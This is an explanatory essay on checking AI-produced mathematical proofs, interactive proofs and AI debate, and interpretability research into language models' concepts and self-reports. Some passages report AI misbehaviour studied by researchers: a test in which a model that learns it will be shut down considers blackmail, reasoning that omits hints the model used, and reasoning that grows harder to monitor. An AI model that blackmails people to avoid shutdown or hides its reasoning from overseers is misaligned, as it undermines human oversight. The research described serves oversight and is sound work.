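In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Instead of a conventional paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the work took about six weeks, and one independent checker accepted the proof in three and a quarter minutes.

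### What people still have to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written separate versions of the kernel in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Code from an untrusted source could also tamper with the software that checks it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers of Alpöge's proof guarded against this by working on an exported copy that could not run instructions.

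Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. People still have to trust some axioms, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

The most important human task is to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square. The statement is true but worthless, because there are no even primes above 2. A small slip in a long definition could make an impressive-looking theorem worthless in the same way, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof.

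The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they dealt with this. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Volunteers copied it into a separate file that did not depend on Alpöge's code. They then used two programs to confirm, without anyone having to read the 17 million lines, that his theorem was exactly the same statement.

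### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

Lean needs the whole proof in writing. In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker instead questions a powerful prover and can be convinced by the answers without assuming that the prover is honest.

The standard example, devised by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson in the 1980s, concerns graphs, which are sets of dots, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the dots of one can make its lines match those of the other exactly. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover only has to supply the renaming. Proving that they are not is harder, because with 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings to rule out, but the procedure does this without trying them.

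1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She scrambles the names of its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new toss and a new scramble each time.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six dots and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot. The prover can tell which one the checker scrambled by seeing whether all the dots are connected. With much larger graphs, the checker may not know how the prover tells them apart, but she doesn't need to.

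If the graphs are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, with a 50 per cent chance of being right each time. A bluffing prover therefore passes all 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. As long as the checker keeps her coin tosses secret, greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds, because the scrambled copy contains no information about which graph it came from.

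In 1990, Adi Shamir proved how far this method extends, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. He showed that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful prover can convince a fast checker who tosses coins, with only a tiny chance that a lie will succeed. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe.

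A small sum illustrates the main idea. Adding up the values of x + 2xy with x and y each set to 0 or 1 gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, but a dishonest prover claims that the total is 5.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added in. The true one is x + 3x = 4x.
2. The prover's formula has to give values at x = 0 and x = 1 that add up to 5. The true formula doesn't, so the prover sends a false one, say 3x + 1.
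3. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 10. The prover's formula gives 31. She puts x = 10 into the original formula and adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1, which gives 10 + 30 = 40. She has caught the lie.

The lines 4x and 3x + 1 meet only at x = 1, so the prover escapes detection only if the checker picks 1. Any other false line would also meet the true one at most once. With only four values, the checker could have added them up herself. With 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but she would need only about 300 rounds, because each round removes a variable. She would also choose from a much wider range of numbers to keep the overall risk of missing a false claim small.

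Shamir extended the method to questions that alternate between "there is a move" and "whatever the reply", as questions about board games do. Beating every human at chess shows only that a machine is stronger than its opponents. With an interactive proof, it could show even a poor player that White can force a win within a given number of moves.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011) that philosophers should take new notions of proof seriously, including interactive proofs. A traditional proof is a text that anyone can read. An interactive proof convinces the person who chose the random questions, but a stranger who reads the transcript can't be sure that the questioner and the prover didn't arrange it beforehand. It can also convince the questioner that an answer is right without explaining why. People who can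 neither solve a problem nor follow its solution may therefore still be able to find out whether a larger mind has the right answer.

The method works only for precisely stated questions. Nobody knows how to turn "Would this treaty keep the peace?" into a formula with variables to remove. The theorem also assumes an enormously powerful prover. To convince anyone of a claim about full-length chess, the prover would have to compute sums that no existing machine could handle, so a program that only plays very well couldn't do it.

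### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge who knows less than either of them decides which was more truthful and useful. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose two accountants disagree about a tax return in front of the ten-year-old boy with the calculator. One says that the expenses come to £2,300. The other says that this is too high, and places the mistake first in the travel section and then in one column. The boy adds up the column and knows who is right. He could not have audited the return, but the second accountant has found the step he needs to check.

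In theory, debate is as powerful as an interactive proof. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can decide any question in PSPACE. But this guarantee applies only to formal questions, and it assumes that the judge never gets the final step wrong. It does not cover a dispute about whether a reading lamp counts as a business expense, which a judge cannot settle by arithmetic.

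Experiments with human judges have given mixed but mostly encouraging results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, tested longer debates between people who could read a whole story, while the judge saw only what they quoted from it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent with no help.

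In "AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims" (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues chose topics on which judges already had opinions, such as Covid-19. Debate between two AI advisers improved the judges' accuracy by up to about ten percentage points over a single adviser. Judges who already held mainstream views benefited most.

The judges in the experiments with stories could have understood the text but didn't have it, so the results don't show what would happen if the debaters used concepts that the judge could not learn. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another problem in 2020, after watching people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that the honest one can't find. The judge then hears one side present a detailed case and the other insist that something must be wrong with it.

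### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an answer to a question that had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The question was whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official statement of the problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

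People know something about how such a proof can work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that is not well-behaved. The outside force they used was not smooth enough to settle the problem, and the AI system seems to have overcome this obstacle. OpenAI describes the result as a vortex that shrinks and stretches like spaghetti while very large terms in the equations almost cancel out. An outsider can learn the principle from these descriptions but can't reconstruct the proof from them.

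In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct. But James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans".

They may also have been studying a different argument from the one Lean checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared the manuscript with the Lean code in October and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean checked only the code, so its certificate doesn't guarantee that the manuscript is correct.

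OpenAI released far more material on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, selected after the company gave a model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions at that point. The rest needed human referees, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors.

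Checking that a proof is correct does not confirm a company's account of how it was produced. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders couldn't check it, even with software.

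By late November, the Riemann proof had the strongest independent support. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of these problems, said in September that the Navier–Stokes question had "apparently been settled" but that it would not hurry its review. Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Before awarding a prize, the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

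People can fully check a proof only if all of it is released. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach unlimited speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that the pair had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

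### What a proof is for

Alpöge does not fully understand his own proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the general approach and Claude supplied several of the key steps. He warned that his summary of the parts he had not mastered "might make zero sense". He said that the code is full of garbage and that most of the argument will probably be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one.

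Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, who had not claimed to be the proof's author in the traditional sense. But Calegari also tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

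In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought people were unhappy with the proof mostly because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted the theorem.

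As a young man, he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians found his papers hard to absorb, and many left the subject, though he thought plenty of good work remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching others how he thought, and the field grew. An AI system that publishes hundreds of dense manuscripts in a day could drive people away in the same way, by producing results faster than explanations.

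Others think that mathematicians value human understanding too highly. Doron Zeilberger predicted in "Theorems for a Price" (1993) that complete certainty would become too expensive for many theorems, so mathematicians would report that a statement was almost certainly true and give the cost of settling it completely. Wolfram expects mathematics to become more like an experimental science, in which people use results that they know hold but can't explain. On this view, a theorem whose proof nobody can follow is no worse than a drug that works for unknown reasons, and if a computer has checked the proof, the theorem is much more certain than the drug's effect.

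This view is persuasive for people who only need to use a result. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof makes all of them secure, whether or not anyone can follow it. But nearly all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the certificate mostly confirmed what they expected. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. A result that contradicts expectations is more informative. OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. If that disproof is right, computer scientists have learned something important even before they can follow it, because they can stop assuming that faster methods are impossible.

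Mathematicians may still come to understand the Riemann proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has published a draft explaining its methods to other mathematicians. The certified proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families for which mathematicians expect the same pattern. If Rubinstein's readers could adapt the methods to one of those wider families themselves, they would have understood the ideas as well as accepted the theorem.

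## Language models with more concepts than we have words for

A language model is a program that continues a text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Unlike Deep Blue, it follows a procedure that no programmer wrote. Developers start with billions of adjustable numbers and let a training program change them slightly, over and over, until the model predicts text well. They understand this process and can inspect every number in the finished model, but they can't tell from the numbers which concepts the model uses.

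Some of a language model's concepts probably have no name in any human language. That would make the model larger than its users in one respect but not overall, since it may fail at things they find easy. People can describe such a system by watching what it does, by examining its internal activity, or by asking it.

### Rising scores and surprising failures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score would have given a forecast of about 166 for September 2026.

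This is *predicting results*, which requires no knowledge of how the models work. But somebody has to decide how the index combines different abilities, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel found to be a weakness of any single scale of intelligence. A user also can't tell from the forecast whether Astra will get her question right.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, arithmetic and moral philosophy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

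The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate the survey answers and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. If people give a model a chance b of being right, it earns b points when it is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, where α measures how serious a mistake is. A person should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1.

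| Model | Score when users need 50% confidence | Score when users need 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at low stakes and worst at the highest stakes. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence, but the numbers support a weaker conclusion. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have had about the model's answers to questions it got wrong. That doubt was about 38 per cent for GPT-4 and 39 per cent for Alpaca, so people would have been almost equally overconfident about both. These figures also estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, not what regular users believe.

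Llama-2 correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after several football players had swapped places, then failed on a nearly identical question about Alice. We would expect a person who could answer one to answer the other. Hayek's method of predicting other minds from one's own is unreliable here because a model that has one ability may lack another that would usually accompany it in a person.

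Later studies found similar problems. In "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that newer models improved most on hard questions and still made mistakes on some easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust them. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right, and that longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. All three studies tested models that are now old, so people may be better or worse at predicting the models of late 2026.

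### Finding features

Researchers can also examine a language model's activations, which are lists of numbers like those in which Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's chess concepts. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it tends to respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has more concepts than numbers in the list, so it represents each concept as a direction across many numbers. Usually only a few concepts matter at once, so the directions can overlap without much confusion.

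A *feature* is a pattern of activity in a language model that responds to one kind of thing, whether or not people have a word for it. Researchers use a second, much simpler network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to look for features.

1. Record the model's activations on a very large amount of text.
2. Give the autoencoder a long list of possible features, each with its own direction. The list is much longer than the list of activations.
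3. For each set of activations, have the autoencoder choose a strength for every feature, with most strengths at zero, and rebuild the activations by adding up the directions in those strengths.
4. Adjust the directions to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty for the total strength used. If x is the original list, x̂ the rebuilt one and f₁, f₂ and so on the strengths, the quantity to reduce is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where λ sets the size of the penalty.

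The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards using fewer features. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with the values (3, 4), and the available directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild (3, 4) exactly with the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone at strength 5. It would use the third, because 5 is less than the combined strength of 7 for the other two.

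In "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but about 65 per cent of them never became active. One active feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

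To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. To test the label, they give a separate model the label and new passages, and ask it to predict where the feature will be active. Forcing the feature on or off, as with the bridge, instead tests whether the feature affects what the model writes.

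A label can pass the first test without revealing much about the model. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders applied to untrained language models with random weights produced features whose labels scored about as well as those from trained models. An untrained model has learned nothing, so its features probably reflect patterns in the text. A good score shows that a label describes the passages, but researchers need other evidence that the model uses the concept.

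The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. In one large example, the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Finding 34 million features in a model therefore does not mean that it has 34 million concepts.

### How much the features leave out

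On average, fewer than 300 of Templeton and colleagues' features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The rest could be noise or include concepts the autoencoder had missed, and it had certainly missed some. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest set.

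In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. To measure how the loss affected GPT-4's behaviour, they ran the model with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features preserved a great deal but lost much of what separates a strong model from a weaker one, which might well include the concepts that are hardest for people to name.

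Even a good set of features doesn't explain how a model combines them. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku activated one another as the model produced an answer. They said their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those covered only part of the process.

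### The part that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started with words and looked for the activity that would lead Anthropic's models to produce them. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, which in mathematics is a table of how each output responds to a small change in each input.

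1. Take the activations at one layer, and calculate how a tiny change in each would affect the model's final activations, at the same point in the text and at later points.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 texts, so that what remains is a general tendency and not the effect of one context.
3. Combine the average with the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. This gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary.
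4. On a new text, list the tokens whose directions match the activations best.

The ranking comes from WJh, apart from a rescaling step, where h is the activations, J is the averaged effects and W is the model's own table. The top-ranked words are those the activations tend to make the model produce sooner or later, even if it doesn't produce them in this text.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 silently. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

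They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They split the activations for a concept into a part they could rebuild from the word directions and a remainder, which contained about 93 per cent of the variation. Swapping the first part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

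About 25 of the word directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Variation measures the amount of activity, not its importance, and features outside the word directions are mostly concerned with syntax and bookkeeping. The figures therefore don't show that a model has nine unnamed thoughts for every one that people can name. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this background activity with the way the brain controls breathing and posture without our noticing.

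The lens can't show how many nameless concepts a model has, because it has one direction for each token and no others. A concept with a two-word name may appear as two separate entries. A concept with no name might appear as several loosely related words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists that made no sense to them and couldn't tell whether these were noise or concepts they had failed to recognise. The lists also leave out how concepts fit together, so "dog", "man" and "bite" would look the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

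Even so, the lens can help *predict acts*. In a test that sometimes leads models to attempt blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening". It also showed "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test as artificial. Someone reading the lens would have known that blackmail was a serious possibility, but not whether the model would try it.

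### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will have to invent words for concepts that have no name. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to share a word. Researchers found a part of a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the machine's version of sentiment might differ from theirs.

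Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that long descriptions in existing words might make new words unnecessary, but they ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. A short word is easier to use and to combine with others, as in "houseboat". It also has to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs round one table would be too specific to be useful, but many people needed a word such as "doomscrolling", which is why it caught on.

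One method adds a new token to a model's vocabulary. Each training example contains a request that uses the token, such as "Give me a ___ answer", along with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the response that shows the concept more likely by adjusting only the list of numbers that represents the token. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the token.

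One of the new words meant "varied". The researchers asked Google's Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9 repeatedly. Random guesses would find a given number within ten attempts about 69 per cent of the time. Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it found the number only about 20 per cent of the time, even with 100 attempts. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

That word taught a human concept to a machine. To learn a concept from the machine instead, the researchers had Gemma rate its own responses and trained a word to stand for what it rated highly. When asked for a response that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. People who read the results could see that Gemma gave effusive language high ratings and refusals low ones, a pattern that is easy to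 describe in English.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked whether a model could itself explain a new word. In a small version of Gemma, they trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short, flattering and wrong answers. They asked the model a series of questions about each word, and a stronger model turned the replies into instructions. They tested the instructions by using them in place of the new word and measuring how far the responses moved from Gemma's normal behaviour (0 per cent) towards the training examples (100 per cent).

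| Concept | New word | Instructions from the model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This is a good way to *check* a model's account of a word, because a false but plausible description would usually fail. The check can still go wrong, because the stronger model may have picked up a habit from the way Gemma wrote its replies rather than from what they said. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

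Some of the synonyms looked strange. One of Gemma's synonyms for a word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of responses from Google's Gemini, a different model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have an effect on models that people wouldn't expect.

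A simpler explanation may account for others. The researchers began training four of the seven new words from the same numbers as the ordinary word "single". One of these four made Gemma use "like", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Those synonyms had almost no effect on Gemma's behaviour and seem to be left over from the starting numbers. The starting numbers can't explain the effect of "lack" on Gemini, because the researchers trained the new word only in Gemma and gave Gemini the ordinary English word.

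People already had all seven concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can explain a concept that people lack. A later experiment in the same paper came closer. The researchers trained a word for responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones, a property with no everyday name. The word worked in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for showing Gemma five examples. A person could get the effect by typing this word yet be unable to pick out such responses herself, so she would not meet the standard for *grasping a concept*.

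### Are models' accounts of themselves accurate?

The easiest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it, but its explanation is often misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. They traced the model's features and found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and had learned the method it used separately, through practice.

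In a 2025 paper, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

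Other evidence is more favourable. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Jan Betley and others in which models trained to make risky bets became more likely to describe themselves as risk-taking, without being trained on such descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they had added the direction for a word such as "lightning", the model named that word in most trials.

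Gurnee and colleagues also help explain why self-reports are only sometimes accurate. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. Its answer therefore didn't predict the language it would write in.

Counting showed the same split. Given a text with lines of about 46 characters, the model broke new lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When somebody asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

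A model can thus correctly report the part of its activity that its reports draw on, while a different part controls what it does. Similarly, people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. This limits what a model's explanations of itself can reveal about unfamiliar concepts. If it uses a concept automatically and has no word for it, it may explain its reasoning only with the nearest human explanation, as happened with the sum.

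### Would any capable mind share our concepts?

People would need fewer new words if every capable mind arrived at much the same concepts. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued for something like this in "Communication with Alien Intelligence" (1985). He wrote that all intelligent problem-solvers face the same limits of space, time and materials, so aliens would need ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and would look for economical ones. He also thought that every evolving mind will eventually find certain ideas because they are much simpler than any others that do the same job.

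Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow ran a few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Some stopped at once, many erased their data, and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. From this, Minsky inferred that aliens would probably have arithmetic much like ours.

This argument works well for arithmetic, but it weakens as ideas become more complicated. There are few very simple programs and a great many longer ones, so two minds searching among the longer ones could easily find different solutions to the same problem. Minds also have different limits. A person's working memory is very small, while a language model can look back at everything in the text it is processing. Concepts that people invented to save memory might be of little use to a model, and it could use some that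 require more working memory than people have.

John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, has a more detailed proposal, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that the world itself favours certain ways of summarising it, so very different minds will tend to form the same concepts. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a dialogue with his colleague David, he defends a version of the hypothesis about types of concept. He suggests that the few types humans use, such as those that nouns, verbs and adjectives stand for, cover everything natural in our world. People may lack words for particular concepts, but they could add new words of the usual kinds.

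He says the idea could be wrong if there are natural types of concept that human minds don't have, or if people use some types that language can't express. He doubts the first because evolution would probably have equipped us with any useful type, and the second because people have spent so long trying to put their thoughts into words. He also suggests a test. If the best description of a flowing liquid needed a type of concept that matched no part of human language, this version of the hypothesis would be false.

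These are arguments rather than evidence, and the one from evolution covers only what was useful to our ancestors. Wentworth himself mentions that new types might become natural if AI transformed the world. Even if his hypothesis is right, a model could have ten million unfamiliar nouns, because "noun" is only one type. A person might be able to learn any one of them but would not live long enough to learn them all.

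In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested convergence directly by comparing networks. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether captions that a language model represents as similar belong to pictures that a vision model represents as similar. The better the language model, the more closely its similarities matched the vision model's. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

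Rishi Jha and colleagues strengthened the case in 2025 with a program that translates between the lists of numbers that different models produce for a text. They trained it without giving it the same text in both forms, which should be possible only if the two models arrange texts in roughly the same shape.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) counts against part of this. It found that bigger networks score higher on common measures of similarity simply because they are bigger. After correcting for size, most of the apparent similarity in overall arrangement disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same few items close together.

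Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models sort things into broad categories much as people do, but that the models' representations only weakly reflect how typical people consider each member to be. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

We can't conclude much from this about minds with other origins. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models from photographs that people chose to take. Some of their agreement with us, and with each other, comes from that shared source. An alien mind that had never learned from human data would be a much better test of Minsky's argument.

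Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also warn against assuming that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. It may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, because they were learning to do what people already did. Beyond that point, a machine improves by doing things people can't, as AlphaGo did with move 37, and its concepts may move away from ours again. If so, evidence that past models' concepts grew closer to ours wouldn't be a good basis for predicting what later models will do.

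### Understanding fire and understanding a log

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that people can in principle understand intelligence. But they also think that nobody understands today's language models, and that even decades of study might not be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first claim by pointing out that things that happen repeatedly usually happen for a reason. The brains that evolved to chip hand axes went on to build nuclear reactors, without first evolving a special region for reactors. Bees build hives but can't build dams. If every ability needed its own machinery, there might be no general principles to find. They add that computer scientists have worked out some of the principles, such as exact ways to weigh how simple a hypothesis is against how well it fits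 the evidence. People also understand Deep Blue completely, so a machine can surpass us at something without being mysterious.

A language model may have no short and complete description, because the same behaviour could arise from many different places inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with fire, which people came to understand even though nobody could say which splinter of a log would become the first ember to float away. An ancient philosopher who watched a hundred logs burn, no two alike, might have wrongly concluded that nobody would ever understand fire.

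The comparison with fire illustrates Hayek's explanation of the principle well, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. People seldom need to know what a particular ember will do, but someone who gives a language model access to her email needs to know what that model will do with it. A general science of intelligence might not be enough for her to predict this, just as the chemistry of burning is not enough to predict what an ember will do.
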